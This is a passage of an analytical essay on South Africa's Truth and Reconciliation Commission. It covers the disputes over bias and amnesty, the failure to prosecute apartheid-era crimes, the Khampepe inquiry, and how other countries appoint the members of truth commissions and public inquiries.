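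Inkatha complained of bias to the Public Protector, the state ombudsman, in October 1997. Two former army generals complained to the same office in January 1998 on behalf of 350 former members of the Defence Force. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission answered both complaints and later reported that the Public Protector had neither taken nor recommended any action. P. W. Botha, De Klerk's predecessor as president, also objected to the commission's membership. The Mail & Guardian's *PW pleads not guilty* (1998) quotes his lawyers as calling the commission "largely composed of former ANC members and sympathisers".

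Inkatha had better grounds than most for complaining about appointments, since it had no representative on the panel that shortlisted the commissioners. It also accused the commission of failing to investigate the killing of 400 of its leaders by the ANC and an allied movement, according to The Irish Times' *De Klerk findings excised from TRC report*. The commission did hold the ANC responsible for violations in its conflict with Inkatha, but that does not show whether the commission investigated those deaths properly.

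### The allegation against Dumisa Ntsebeza

In October 1997, testimony linked Dumisa Ntsebeza, the commissioner in charge of investigations, to the December 1993 attack on the Heidelberg Tavern in Cape Town, in which four people died. A gardener named Bennett Sibaya said he had seen men moving weapons into a white Audi after the attack, and the number plate he gave was Ntsebeza's.

Sibaya retracted the story within about a week, in a private meeting with Tutu. According to the Mail & Guardian, he said people had tortured him in 1994 and told him to memorise Ntsebeza's photograph and car registration. Brümmer (1997) wrote in *Who is … Dumisa Ntsebeza?* that the retraction came while the other commissioners were still discussing Ntsebeza's future. In an interview published by SABC, however, Ntsebeza recalled that they had already decided unanimously that he should keep working.

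Mandela appointed a judge, Richard Goldstone, to investigate. *Goldstone clears Ntsebeza* (Mail & Guardian, 1997) reports that Goldstone cleared Ntsebeza that December and recommended charging Sibaya with perjury, but could not establish who had conspired with him. Sibaya had named a police superintendent as his torturer, but *Gardener names cop in Ntsebeza set-up* (Thornycroft, 1997) reports that the officer had died in a car crash three months earlier. A court later jailed Sibaya for three years, according to *Pensioner jailed for false TRC testimony* (Mail & Guardian, 2002). Sibaya said the police had beaten him into lying.

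Whoever coached Sibaya was probably targeting Ntsebeza as a lawyer rather than the commission, since Sibaya gave the police his first statement five days after the attack, almost two years before Mandela appointed the commissioners. The lie threatened the commission only in 1997, when Sibaya repeated it to the commission's own investigators and raised doubts about the choice of members. Ntsebeza's colleagues could not convincingly clear him themselves, whatever they decided about his job, so it was right to bring in an outside judge.

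The case also exposed a weakness in using police officers on loan. According to the Mail & Guardian, Captain John Lubbe, who had first uncovered Sibaya's claims, told Goldstone that when he left the commission he took the case files because he did not trust people there.

Ntsebeza later testified to another inquiry about more direct pressure. He said that Tienie Groenewald, a former head of military intelligence, summoned him to a Johannesburg hotel in 1996 or 1997, and that generals had tried to stop him "digging too deep" (Daily Maverick, 2026). This is one man's memory of events nearly thirty years earlier, though he said the commission's head of investigations, who has since died, went with him to the hotel.

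### Amnesty for 37 ANC members

On 28 November 1997 the Amnesty Committee granted amnesty to 37 ANC members, some of them prominent leaders, without hearing any evidence. In largely identical applications, they had accepted responsibility for whatever ANC members had done in carrying out the organisation's policy, but said they did not know what those acts were and had committed none themselves.

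The commission had no power to overrule its own committee, so it asked the High Court to do so. Tutu argued that the committee had not identified any offences, so it could not have judged whether they were political, whether the applicants had disclosed everything or whether the Act required a hearing. The court set the amnesties aside and sent the applications back.

The commission announced on 13 January 1998 that it intended to seek a review, before either it or the National Party had gone to court. The National Party filed its own challenge a few days before the commission did, but the earlier announcement suggests that the commission did not act only under pressure. The episode also counts against the view that the commission was an instrument of the ruling ANC, because it went to court to remove legal protection from ANC members.

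### Botha's refusal to testify

The commission wanted to question Botha about the State Security Council, the top security body of the 1980s, which he had chaired. He sent a written submission of more than 1,800 pages but would not appear in person. His lawyers complained that nobody had read it and that the commission's questions mirrored the ANC's. The Deseret News (1997) reported that a subpoena for 5 December 1997 was defective, so the commission issued another for 19 December. Botha did not appear on that date either.

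A magistrate convicted Botha in August 1998 and sentenced him to a fine of 10,000 rand or a year in prison, with a further year suspended. In June 1999, a High Court judge set the conviction aside. The commission's active term had run out on 14 December 1997, before the date of the hearing, and the law extending it came into force only after the commission had issued the subpoena. Ferreira (1999), in *Botha will 'escape responsibility'*, reported the commission's complaint that a technical defence had outweighed the nation's need for truth. Botha's lawyers replied, largely correctly, that the commission had only itself to blame.

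Even a flawless subpoena might not have helped much. The commission's power to hold hearings ended on 31 July 1998, three weeks before the conviction, so a witness who could afford the fine could avoid testifying by refusing until that date.

In June 1998 Wouter Basson, who had led the army's chemical and biological weapons programme, asked the High Court to excuse him from testifying before the commission while he faced criminal charges. His objection was more reasonable than Botha's, although the Act already limited how prosecutors could use his answers. The court would normally have heard the case after the relevant committee's term had expired, but the commission persuaded it to act urgently. The judge ordered Basson to appear on 29 July, two days before the term ended.

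### The fight over publication in October 1998

The commission planned to give Mandela its report on 29 October 1998. On 1 September it sent De Klerk the finding it intended to make about him. According to The Irish Times, the commission had provisionally concluded that he was an "accessory after the fact" to police bombings of the headquarters of the South African Council of Churches and of a trade union federation in the late 1980s. De Klerk denied it, and on 26 October he asked the High Court to keep the finding out of the report, alleging bias.

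Tutu wanted to fight de Klerk's effort to remove the finding, but the commission's lawyers warned that an interdict, a court order forbidding publication, could stop the whole report from reaching Mandela. The commission could not risk a delay, so it agreed with de Klerk to leave the finding out for the time being. The report was already at the printers, so a black patch covering half a page appeared in place of the finding. The court did not decide whether the finding was justified.

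After the handover, the full commission was suspended and only the Amnesty Committee kept working. After Mandela's office tried to broker a settlement, the committee negotiated new wording with De Klerk. He accepted that his police commissioner had told him about the order to bomb Khotso House, the churches' headquarters. He also accepted that his 1996 statement to the commission, in which he denied that any colleague had authorised gross violations, was "indefensible". The Truth and Reconciliation Commission published the new wording in 2003 but noted that the full commission had never discussed it. The Mail & Guardian called it a diluted version of the 1998 finding. It was milder, but it included a concession from De Klerk that the commission could not have obtained by publishing a finding he disputed.

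The ANC had received its notice on 24 August, with fifteen days to reply. It asked for more time and a meeting. The commission refused the meeting but eventually extended the deadline to 5 October. The ANC sent its submission on 19 October, ten days before the handover. The commission replied that the submission was too late, though some commissioners had seen it and editors had already corrected much of the factual material it disputed. In the early hours of 29 October, the ANC asked the High Court to stop publication of any part of the report that implicated it in gross violations until the commission had considered its submission.

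The court dismissed the ANC's application that morning, and the commission handed over the report a little over two hours later, CBS News reported. According to the commission's summary of the judgment, the ANC had missed a lawful deadline and had not argued that fifteen days was unreasonably short. The Independent reported that the case had split the ANC, with Mandela apparently opposed to it and Thabo Mbeki, his chosen successor, in favour.

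In the ANC's *Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC)*, the party denied trying to gag the commission and said it only wanted its answers considered. Fifteen days was a short time to answer findings spread over several volumes, but the ANC had had eight weeks by the time it replied. The order it sought would have let a governing party hold up the findings against it by answering late. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the ANC also accused the commission of "criminalizing" the liberation struggle. The commission answered that the Act required it to judge violations by all sides, and that its report had set out the ANC's position as a liberation movement. Its findings against the ANC rested partly on the party's own submissions and on inquiries the ANC had set up itself.

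De Klerk succeeded where the ANC failed partly because of printing. Boraine told The Christian Science Monitor, in *S. Africa's Truth Report*, that a few paragraphs about De Klerk were easy to delete, while the ANC material ran through at least three volumes. In the same article, the director of Lawyers for Human Rights took opposition from both parties as a sign that the report was probably very balanced. This is weak evidence, because a careless report would also have annoyed both parties.

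### Inkatha and the last volumes

Inkatha's litigation lasted longest. The commission had found the party responsible for killings, mass attacks and collusion with the security forces, and had held the party's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, accountable. In December 1998 Inkatha demanded all the evidence behind these findings. It lost in the High Court a year later and appealed. While the appeal was pending, the commission agreed to hand over the record, with protection for confidential witnesses, because a new access-to-information law would soon entitle the party to it. The request was reasonable, and granting it did not threaten the report.

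In October 2000 Inkatha also asked the High Court to review 37 findings. The commission objected that the party had waited two years without a satisfactory explanation. On 27 August 2002 Inkatha, by then a partner in the national government, obtained an interim order that blocked the last two volumes until the review was over, according to Human Rights Watch.

Inkatha and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission settled in January 2003. The commission changed some lesser findings to refer to "members and/or supporters" of Inkatha instead of the party itself, and made similar changes for the ANC and others. It refused to alter its finding that Inkatha had helped to create a hit squad, or its conclusions about Buthelezi's accountability. As part of the settlement, it printed an appendix in which Inkatha and Buthelezi explained why they disagreed. This seems a better remedy than blacking out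 a finding, because readers could see both the finding and the objection.

The commission presented the last volumes to Mbeki, by then president, on 21 March 2003, more than four years after the first five. The last volumes contained the final list of victims and the recommendations for reparations. The Mail & Guardian reported that Inkatha's court order had delayed both the report and the state's compensation of victims.

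## Why few prosecutions followed, and the Khampepe Commission

The South African commission could refuse a killer amnesty, but it could not put him on trial. That was up to the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA), which Parliament created in 1998. The commission passed on about 300 cases in which people had failed to get amnesty or had never applied, most of them involving former police officers. In a 2023 legal opinion, *The TRC Component and TRC Prosecutions*, Ntsebeza and Kazee counted only a handful of prosecutions between 2003 and 2017. Dumisa Ntsebeza had run the commission's investigations, so he was assessing what the state had done with his own work. Most of the officers who had stayed silent because they thought it safer than confessing avoided prosecution.

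By 2023 the NPA had 133 cases open. Many others could no longer be prosecuted because witnesses and suspects had died or evidence had disappeared. Some families had hired private investigators and relied on unpaid lawyers to find out how their relatives died.

Part of this has innocent explanations. The old government had destroyed many of the records that prosecutors needed, and the cases kept changing hands. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Zuma and Another v Chairperson of the Judicial Commission of Inquiry* (2026) summarises an account by Bulelani Ngcuka, who headed the NPA from 1998 to 2004. A Human Rights Investigation Unit first sorted the cases, and he then sent them to part of the Scorpions, the NPA's own investigators. They later went to a Priority Crimes Litigation Unit, then to regional offices in 2019 and a new "TRC Component" in 2021. Even then, according to Ntsebeza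 and Kazee, disputes over money for police forensic work and over who would pay the accused officers' lawyers needed urgent attention.

### The alleged interference

The other explanation is that politicians stopped the cases. In April 2003 President Thabo Mbeki told Parliament that a further amnesty would infringe the constitution and that the NPA would decide whom to prosecute. But Anton Ackermann, who headed the Priority Crimes Litigation Unit, has said he was told in 2004 to wait for an official task team to settle how prosecutors should handle the cases. Prosecutors have also alleged that the police withdrew their support.

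Mbeki's government had a possible motive for avoiding prosecutions. The High Court had set aside the blanket amnesties for 37 ANC members, including Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, who later became president, and the Amnesty Committee then refused their applications. Trials of apartheid officers might have led to demands for trials of ANC leaders. A later inquiry asked Mbeki to answer an allegation that the ANC government had held secret talks with representatives of the old army and security police between 1998 and early 2004, mainly to find a way to avoid prosecutions through legislation. If the allegation, still unproven, is true, the two sides tried to agree not to pursue each other's crimes, which was the danger in letting them design the truth commission together.

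The 2005 prosecution policy is easier to assess because its text is public. It covered crimes from the political conflict committed before 11 May 1994. Someone facing prosecution could send the national director, the head of the NPA, a sworn statement with a full account of the crime. If the national director found enough evidence for a trial, he then had to weigh other factors before deciding whether to prosecute. Several factors, such as full disclosure, a political motive and whether the offender had acted on orders, came almost directly from the amnesty law. Others were new, including remorse, ill health, the offender's "degree of indoctrination" and the effect of a trial on nation-building.

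The policy looked a lot like a second amnesty with weaker safeguards. Victims had been able to oppose an amnesty application at a public hearing, whereas the policy relied on written statements and required the national director to obtain victims' views only as far as reasonably possible. Officials from the intelligence agency, the police and the justice department would assist the prosecutors. The national director also had to tell the justice minister about every decision he had taken or intended to take, so a minister who wanted to block a prosecution would have heard about it in time. But the director had to publish his reasons for not prosecuting, and victims could still sue or bring a private prosecution, both of which amnesty had ruled out.

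Thembisile Nkadimeng, whose sister Nokuthula Simelane disappeared after the Security Branch abducted her, challenged the policy together with the widows of the Cradock Four and three organisations. According to the High Court of South Africa's *Nkadimeng and Others v National Director of Public Prosecutions and Others* (2008), the government replied that the policy did not let the national director drop a case when he had sufficient evidence. That seems inconsistent with the policy's text, under which he considered the extra factors only after finding the evidence adequate. The government also argued that the challenge was premature, since he had not yet dropped a case under the policy and did not intend to use it as the families feared.

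The court struck down the amendments in December 2008, as Legalbrief's *Court throws out NPA amnesty policy* reports. But the ruling removed only one basis for declining to prosecute and didn't make the NPA bring anyone to trial. In 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a special scheme for pardoning people convicted of political crimes, which was another attempt to deal with the commission's unfinished work. It found the scheme irrational because it excluded victims and their families.

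Vusi Pikoli became national director in 2005, and Mbeki suspended him in September 2007. He and other senior NPA officials later confirmed under oath that there had been political interference, according to BusinessLIVE's *Political interference hindered prosecution of apartheid era crimes, says NPA* (2019). Pikoli's testimony is important because he was in charge when much of the interference allegedly took place. His suspension is weaker evidence of interference in the apartheid cases, because either of two other things could explain it. The government said his relationship with the justice minister had broken down, and he was trying to arrest the national police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, at the time.

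### The admission in the Rodrigues case

In 2018 the NPA charged João Rodrigues, a former Security Branch officer, with the 1971 murder of the activist Ahmed Timol. Rodrigues asked the High Court to stop the prosecution permanently because of the delay. The NPA had to explain why it had waited so long, and in early 2019 a senior prosecutor, Torie Pretorius, said in court papers that the NPA "does not deny" that the executive had taken political steps to manage the investigations. Ten former truth commissioners were outraged, and together with several victims' families they called on President Cyril Ramaphosa to set up an inquiry.

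In June 2019, the High Court refused to stop Rodrigues's prosecution. It found that an executive decision had halted all investigations into these cases from about 2003 until 2017. Daily Maverick's *NPA allowed manipulation of criminal justice system in TRC cases* (2019) adds that the court held the NPA in breach of the constitution for letting this happen. The Supreme Court of Appeal (2021) dismissed his appeal, but he died later that year without standing trial.

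An institution's admission of wrongdoing is usually credible, though this one also let prosecutors pass some of the blame to politicians. But it was risky for the NPA, because a defendant complaining about delay could use it against the prosecution. I give it considerable weight as evidence that something improper happened, and much less as evidence of who was responsible. Ntsebeza and Kazee thought a proper investigation still had to hear the politicians' side.

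The High Court told the national director to look into improper influence on the NPA, according to Politicsweb's *NPA and DPCI enhance collaboration to investigate and prosecute TRC cases*. This left the NPA investigating itself. Almost four years later it commissioned Ntsebeza and Kazee, who had three months and no power to summon anyone. Their brief included deciding whether there was reason to believe someone had committed the crime of improperly interfering with prosecutors. They said they could not definitively assess the interference and recommended that the NPA seek an independent commission of inquiry.

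### The families' settlement

On 17 January 2025 a group of 25 families, known as the Calata Group, took the government to court, alleging that the executive, the NPA, the police and other state bodies had colluded in suppressing the cases or gone along with it. The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa extends term of Khampepe Commission of inquiry* describes the inquiry as part of an agreement reached in settlement talks. Ramaphosa established the inquiry by proclamation on 29 May 2025, more than six years after the former commissioners had asked for one.

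The chair is Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge who had served on the Amnesty Committee. Frans Kgomo, a retired High Court judge president, and Andrea Gabriel, a senior advocate, sit with her. The terms of reference require the commission to examine whether anyone has tried since 2003 to stop the cases from being investigated or prosecuted, who did so and why, and whether police or prosecutors colluded. The commission can recommend prosecutions and say whether the state should pay constitutional damages, meaning compensation for breaching constitutional rights, but it cannot order payment, which a court could have done.

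Ramaphosa leads the ANC, whose governments the commission is investigating. He appointed its members, set its terms of reference, decides whether it gets more time and will receive its report. The terms of reference have no end date, so they also cover his years as deputy president and president. He therefore has more control over this inquiry than Mandela had over the truth commission, whose founding law gave Parliament a say in removing commissioners and extending their work.

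There is little sign so far that Ramaphosa has used this control to protect his party. The terms of reference are fairly direct, and the commission can compel witnesses and demand documents, with criminal penalties for refusal. He has granted all three extensions, the second after considering submissions for and against. But all of this depended on his willingness, and a president who wanted a less thorough inquiry could have let the deadline pass.

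### What former officials have said

Pikoli, Ackermann and Silas Ramaite, a former acting national director, have given accounts that support the allegation of interference. Ngcuka, the former NPA spokesman Mthunzi Mhaga and former ministers have denied it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ngcuka left in 2004, before the new prosecution policy and before Pikoli took over, so his account of his own time in office and Pikoli's account of what followed could both be right. Ackermann's account of 2004 is harder to reconcile with the denials, because it concerns a specific instruction to wait.

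The two sides may also disagree about what counts as interference. The constitution requires the national director to get the justice minister's agreement when setting prosecution policy. A former minister could honestly describe a task team on guidelines as policy work, while a prosecutor who had to put his cases on hold until the team finished would call the same work obstruction. The commission will have to find out whether ministers were making general rules or trying to stop particular prosecutions. Minutes and letters from the time would help more than memories of conversations from twenty years ago.

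Shamila Batohi, who headed the NPA until January 2026, testified in April 2026. Unfinished TRC's *Batohi, former NDPP, accepts political interference took place before her term* (2026) reports that she confirmed the NPA had admitted interference in the Rodrigues case and had not changed its position by the time she left. Her testimony makes it harder for the NPA to withdraw the admission, but she wasn't in charge during the years in question, so her evidence adds little about what happened then.

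### The attempt to remove Khampepe

In September 2025 the commission notified Mbeki and Zuma that evidence might implicate them. In December both asked Khampepe to recuse herself. She had been a truth commissioner and a member of the Amnesty Committee until 2001, and had sat on the panel that refused amnesty to both men. From September 1998 to December 1999 she was also a deputy head of the NPA, to which the truth commission referred the cases.

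The two former presidents also objected to her handling of a complaint about Ishmael Semenya, the commission's chief evidence leader, who presents witnesses. He had represented the national director and the justice minister in the Nkadimeng case. The families raised the conflict first, and Khampepe replied that she was inclined to keep him from questioning NPA officials about the 2005 policy. Semenya then interviewed Ramaite about the policy and other topics. The NPA and the justice department applied to have him removed, but the commission refused. Semenya's conflict looks more direct than Khampepe's, because he had acted for the officials defending a policy the commission must examine.

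On 30 January 2026, Khampepe refused to step down. She said the inquiry covered the period since 2003, after she had left both institutions, and that the two men had offered only general suspicions. The Foundation for Human Rights' *Survivors and Victims' Families Welcome Dismissal of Recusal Applications Against Justice Khampepe* (2026) supported her. Here the victims defended the chair against politicians whom the inquiry might criticise.

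Ramaphosa made her position more difficult by telling the High Court that he had not known about her work at the truth commission and the NPA, and that he "would not have appointed her" if he had. This is surprising, since the truth commission's report names her as a member of the Amnesty Committee. At best, his office had checked her background badly. His statement also helped two former leaders of his party challenge an inquiry into their governments, whether or not he intended it to.

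Two of the three High Court judges dismissed the case because Mbeki and Zuma had not obtained the Chief Justice's consent to sue a judge. The third would have removed Khampepe. The Constitutional Court of South Africa unanimously rejected the argument about consent because Khampepe had retired and a commission is not a court, according to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026).

The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether there was a reasonable apprehension of bias, meaning that a reasonable and informed person would fear that the decision-maker might not be impartial. This test doesn't require proof of actual bias, but the person seeking recusal must provide evidence, and courts start by presuming that judges are impartial. The families argued that commissioners should be harder to disqualify than judges, because they investigate and don't make binding rulings. Judge Leona Theron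 refused to make commissioners harder to disqualify. She left open whether they should be easier to disqualify, since they need not be judges or have taken a judicial oath.

On 31 August 2026 the court dismissed the challenge by five votes to four. Acting Judge Nuku, writing for four of the five, held that Khampepe's past employment was not enough to establish bias without evidence that Khampepe had learned something relevant to the alleged suppression. Judge Vincent Saldanha, who had run the Human Rights Investigation Unit in 1999, had told the commission that his service fell outside its period and that he had no relevant documents. Nuku saw no reason to think Khampepe knew more than Saldanha did. Judge Owen Rogers agreed in a separate judgment that Mbeki and Zuma had not established bias.

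Theron, writing for the four dissenters, thought the 2003 boundary was artificial. The commission itself had asked Mbeki about events going back to 1998 and had approached Saldanha about a unit that existed while Khampepe was at the NPA. Khampepe might have to make findings against her former employer and colleagues, and could have been a witness herself. Theron put much weight on Khampepe's failure to explain what she had done at the NPA. In her recusal ruling, Khampepe said only that she was not aware of having been involved in any specific policy on these cases. Semenya later denied that Khampepe had played any role in the unit.

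The majority's rule is workable, and a stricter one might have excluded many of the people who know this history. Judge Jody Kollapen, who had written the High Court's Rodrigues judgment, was in the majority. But the dissenters were more convincing about disclosure. Khampepe was best placed to say what her job had involved, and Theron thought that a full account might have left her opponents without a strong case. Because she didn't give that account, anyone the final report criticises can point out that four of the nine judges would have removed her.

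Mbeki and Zuma had challenged only Khampepe's impartiality. They did not ask the court to review Ramaphosa's decision to appoint her, although Nuku suggested that this was the obvious course for someone who believed a commissioner was biased. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a president should choose the members of an inquiry into his own party's governments.

### Running out of time

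The litigation also used up the commission's time. The first extension, in December 2025, gave it until 29 May 2026 to finish its inquiry (Sithole, 2025, *Judicial Commission of Inquiry into TRC cases granted extension as delays continue*) and until 31 July to deliver its report. The Constitutional Court did not hear the recusal case until 29 June, and summonses for Mbeki and Zuma to testify were on hold until 1 September. Without the second extension, to 18 December, the case would have outlasted the inquiry. P. W. Botha had similarly benefited from the truth commission's expiry dates. The former presidents said they had waited until December to object because they needed time to plan their strategy, an explanation the Constitutional Court found less than wholly satisfactory.

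Ramaphosa granted a third extension on 26 November 2026 because many witnesses had yet to testify. SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 31 March 2027 for the inquiry and 31 May 2027 for the final report, followed by 60 days for winding down. If the commission recommends prosecutions, the NPA, whose conduct the commission is investigating, will decide whether to bring them.

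## Who chooses the members

The Khampepe ruling left open who should appoint an inquiry. If the investigated party chooses the members, it may not need to interfere again, because sympathetic people will already hold the seats. Four methods of appointment are common: the executive picks the members directly, a panel draws up a shortlist from public nominations, foreigners sit alongside nationals, or a body outside the government chooses the members.

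### Appointment by the executive

In Britain a minister decides whether to hold a public inquiry, names its chair and members, and pays for it from public funds. Nobody outside the government has a veto. A witness told the UK Parliament that the minister can also dismiss the chair or a panel member, restrict public access and withhold material from publication. The witness said that no minister had interfered so far, but that the powers remained a concern. South Africa's truth commissioners had better protection, since dismissing one required the South African Parliament's agreement.

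Ministers sometimes consult the people most affected, but this doesn't give those people a veto. After the British government announced an inquiry into grooming gangs in June 2025, it set up a liaison panel of survivors, and several had resigned by mid-October. In *The government must explain and defend its grooming gang inquiry decisions*, McKee (2025) argues that such disagreement doesn't mean an inquiry has failed, but that an inquiry will fail if ministers cannot convincingly defend their choices.

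Direct appointment has worked well in at least one case. *Why Political Appointments to Truth Commissions Cause Difficulties for these Institutions* (Sarkin and Bhandari, 2020) compares appointments in many countries, including Chile. In 1990, Chile's president chose all eight commissioners, four of them allies of the old regime and four seen as its opponents, and later commissions copied the idea. But he had just replaced the regime under investigation, so he was not choosing his own investigators. Morocco's king was much closer to the abuses his commission examined, and people still doubted its independence even though some members had been political prisoners or exiles.

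### Selection panels and public nominations

Public nominations and interviews bring in candidates the government might not have thought of, and give outsiders a chance to object. South Africa's panel used both. Nepal and Zimbabwe adopted similar procedures with much worse results.

Nepal's civil war between the state and Maoist rebels killed more than 12,000 people between 1996 and 2006. In February 2015 the government set up two commissions, one for disappearances and one for other abuses. A Recommendation Committee proposed the commissioners, but the government chose four of the committee's five members. It gave three of those seats to nominees of the largest parties: the Nepali Congress, the Maoists and another communist party, the CPN-UML.

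The committee accepted applications for nine days in September 2014. In December, before publishing any names, it met the leaders of the three parties at the prime minister's residence. In January it published a shortlist of 68 names, although Sarkin and Bhandari count only 64 applications. The public had five days to object and nobody did, but many human rights activists and prominent lawyers had already boycotted the process. The law barred members of political parties only "at the time of appointment", so a candidate could resign from a party first and still be eligible. Press reports and critics linked each of the truth commission's five members to a party.

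Rival parties kept each other honest to some extent in South Africa. They had less reason to in Nepal, where both sides of the war had committed summary executions and torture, and the parties generally wanted an amnesty. Bargaining over seats protected each party from the others but gave victims no one on the committee to speak for them. In May 2016 two of the parties made a coalition deal that directed the authorities to withdraw wartime prosecutions and grant amnesty to alleged perpetrators.

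Well into their terms, the two commissions had received about 66,000 complaints and had not begun to investigate them. The choice of members does not fully explain the delay, because the government also supplied the commissions' money and most of their staff, and in 2017 it sent almost everyone at the disappearances commission to work on elections. Bhandari founded a network of families of the disappeared, so the article is partly a participant's account, but the government's control of the selection committee was written into the law.

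Zimbabwe's National Peace and Reconciliation Commission had a more open appointment procedure on paper. *Debunking the Myth of Independence of the NPRC Commissioners in Zimbabwe* (Mwonzora, 2023) reports that a parliamentary committee invites public nominations, interviews candidates in public and sends the president at least twelve names for eight seats. The president chooses the chair after consulting that committee and the Judicial Service Commission. Robert Mugabe swore in the first members in 2016, and Emmerson Mnangagwa swore in the second group in 2021. Both led ZANU-PF, the party whose officials and supporters are most implicated in the country's political violence.

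If the committee sends exactly twelve names, the president can reject only four. Four loyalists on the list can then give him half the eight seats, and eight can give him all of them. The constitution sets no maximum, and a longer list gives him more room to avoid independent candidates. So the protection depends on the parliamentary committee. Mwonzora argues that ruling-party majorities tend to turn such committees into rubber stamps, and also blames Zimbabwe's opposition for letting compromised candidates through.

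The second group included Obert Gutu, who became the commission's spokesman. He had publicly praised Mnangagwa and attacked the main opposition party, although the constitution forbids commissioners to act in a partisan manner. Mwonzora's interviews with activists, politicians, victims and commission staff show widespread distrust of the commissioners, but not that loyalty changed any particular finding. One survivor believed that Commissioner Netty Musanhu had to leave in 2020 because she sympathised too much with victims, but Mwonzora lists her resignation as voluntary.

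### Why equal vetoes may not help

The two sides can share control by striking names from a list. Suppose they must choose a chair from seven candidates, numbered from most to least favourable to the investigated party, and each side strikes three. The investigated party removes 5, 6 and 7, the other side removes 1, 2 and 3, and candidate 4 remains. Neither side could have got a better result by striking different names.

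Candidate 4 is in the middle of the list, but the list may not represent everyone who could do the job. Suppose 21 people are qualified, numbered in the same way. A neutral official might list every third person, giving 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. Equal strikes would leave number 11, the middle of the whole group.

Suppose the 21 people available to chair the inquiry are numbered from most to least favourable to the investigated party, and that party writes the list of candidates. It offers numbers 1 to 7. The other side strikes 1 to 3, the investigated party strikes 5 to 7, and number 4 becomes chair. The other side has used all three of its vetoes, but the chair is still more favourable to the investigated party than 17 of the 21 people available.

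The investigated party doesn't need to write the whole list to determine the result. If it supplies numbers 1 to 4 and someone else supplies the other three names, number 4 is still the one left after each side strikes three. If it supplies only three names, the other side can strike them all. If each side supplies three partisans and a neutral body adds one candidate from the middle, the strikes remove the partisans and leave the neutral body's choice. Equal vetoes therefore protect the result only if the investigated party controls fewer than half the names.

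The example also assumes that the two sides want opposite things and know enough about the candidates to rank them. If both sides feared prosecution, as Nepal's parties did, each might strike the most determined investigators.

### Adding foreign members

The UN Secretary-General appointed the one foreign member of Guatemala's 1997 truth commission, who then chose the other two members, both Guatemalans, in consultation with political parties. Because an outsider controlled the selection, no member owed the seat to the Guatemalan government or army. Foreign governments paid most of the commission's costs.

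Without that control, a foreign member gives much less protection. In Mauritius, the president selected the foreign chair like any other presidential appointee. Sierra Leone's commission also included foreigners, but its reputation for independence suffered because people thought the national members were close to the governing party.

Kenya had the same problem with its chair. A group of senior African figures that had helped deal with the violence after the 2007 election nominated three foreign commissioners, and the president formally appointed them. But the chair, Ambassador Bethuel Kiplagat, faced accusations of human rights violations. Whether or not they were true, the commission would have had to investigate its own chair or leave his conduct out. He stepped aside under pressure in November 2010, while the commission was still collecting evidence. De Greiff's proposed eligibility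 rule would probably have excluded a former ambassador from an inquiry into the state he had served.

The foreign members could not protect the commission's budget either. Betty Murungi, a former commissioner, accused the government of keeping the commission "un-resourced" so that it would find nothing. Donors can cover such a shortage, but bad appointments also deter them, as Nigeria's Oputa Commission found.

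A foreign chair who doesn't know the country can hire staff who do, but it is much harder for a national member to get rid of ties to an investigated party. People commonly object to foreign members because they don't know the country and its people have no reason to accept their judgment. ICTJ, which advises on truth commissions, accepts that national commissioners bring first-hand knowledge, but warns that internal conflicts may affect their impartiality. Nationality is also a poor guide to local knowledge. All twelve of Peru's commissioners were Peruvian, but critics complained that they came from the cities, unlike most victims, and needed interpreters to talk to the victims.

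The complaint about legitimacy is more serious, because hiring local staff won't answer it. Liberia tried a compromise. Three international advisers, two chosen by the regional body ECOWAS and one by the UN, took part in its commission without a vote, but the commission still complained of international "interference". Guatemala's arrangement seems better to me than either extreme, since an outsider chose the members but most of them were Guatemalan.

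### Appointment by an outside body

A country can also have a domestic official outside the government choose the members. Under a 1968 Israeli law, the president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of a state commission of inquiry. The commission acts independently of the government and has full investigative powers, but the government normally decides whether to set one up.

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused to establish a state commission of inquiry. The Israel Democracy Institute op-ed *Israel's government-appointed October 7 probe is no substitute for independent inquiry* quotes him as saying that what matters most is who appoints the investigators.

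A lawmaker from Netanyahu's party proposed a six-member commission instead. The coalition and the opposition would try to agree on all six, with the support of 80 of the 120 members of parliament. If they failed, each side would choose three. Ynet's *Government-backed Oct. 7 probe bill drops ‘independent inquiry’ pledge, sparking cover-up claims* describes a draft that let the state comptroller fill the opposition's seats if it refused to cooperate. The bill passed its first reading 59 to 0 in July 2026, with the opposition boycotting.

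Although the seats would be split equally, the speaker of parliament would have the final say over appointments, which would give the coalition control, according to The Media Line's *Knesset Advances Bill for Politically Appointed Oct. 7 Inquiry*. Khalil and Dincel (2026), in *Israeli lawmakers back preliminary reading of bill*, cite an Israeli television report that the commission could start work with only Netanyahu's appointees. An equal split is not a safeguard if one side also controls what happens when the other refuses to take part.

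Shimon Buskila, whose son died in the October 7 attack, objected to letting "the investigated party" decide "who the investigator is" (Ynet, *Knesset panel advances political inquiry bill as families demand state commission*). The government replied that judges would violate the separation of powers if they ordered a state commission. After an election gave Netanyahu's opponents a majority, parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a bill to create a five-member state commission (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*).

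The Supreme Court had clashed with Netanyahu's government over other issues, so some of his supporters did not regard its president as neutral. The Israel Democracy Institute found 74 per cent support for a state commission. But Israel National News' *Does the public support* reports a December 2025 survey by the Jewish People Policy Institute in which only 21 per cent wanted the Supreme Court president to choose the members alone. Another 27 per cent wanted him to choose with a named colleague, and 28 per cent preferred an equal political split. The two results are compatible because the second survey made people pick among several methods. They suggest that many Israelis wanted a state commission but were not attached to the way the law appoints one.

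Israel's experience also shows that an independent appointer is of limited use if they have to wait for the government to request an inquiry. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* points out a similar problem in Britain, where ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, even when they are responsible for the institutions concerned. Williams (2026), in *Public inquiries*, proposes ending that monopoly and creating a permanent, independent Council of Inquiries.

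### Does independence make the findings more credible?

Governments often appoint judges to inquiries, hoping that people will believe the judges' findings. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested whether people do in two online experiments on 474 British citizens. All participants read a made-up news story, based on a real case, about a health department that had approved a harmful arthritis drug.

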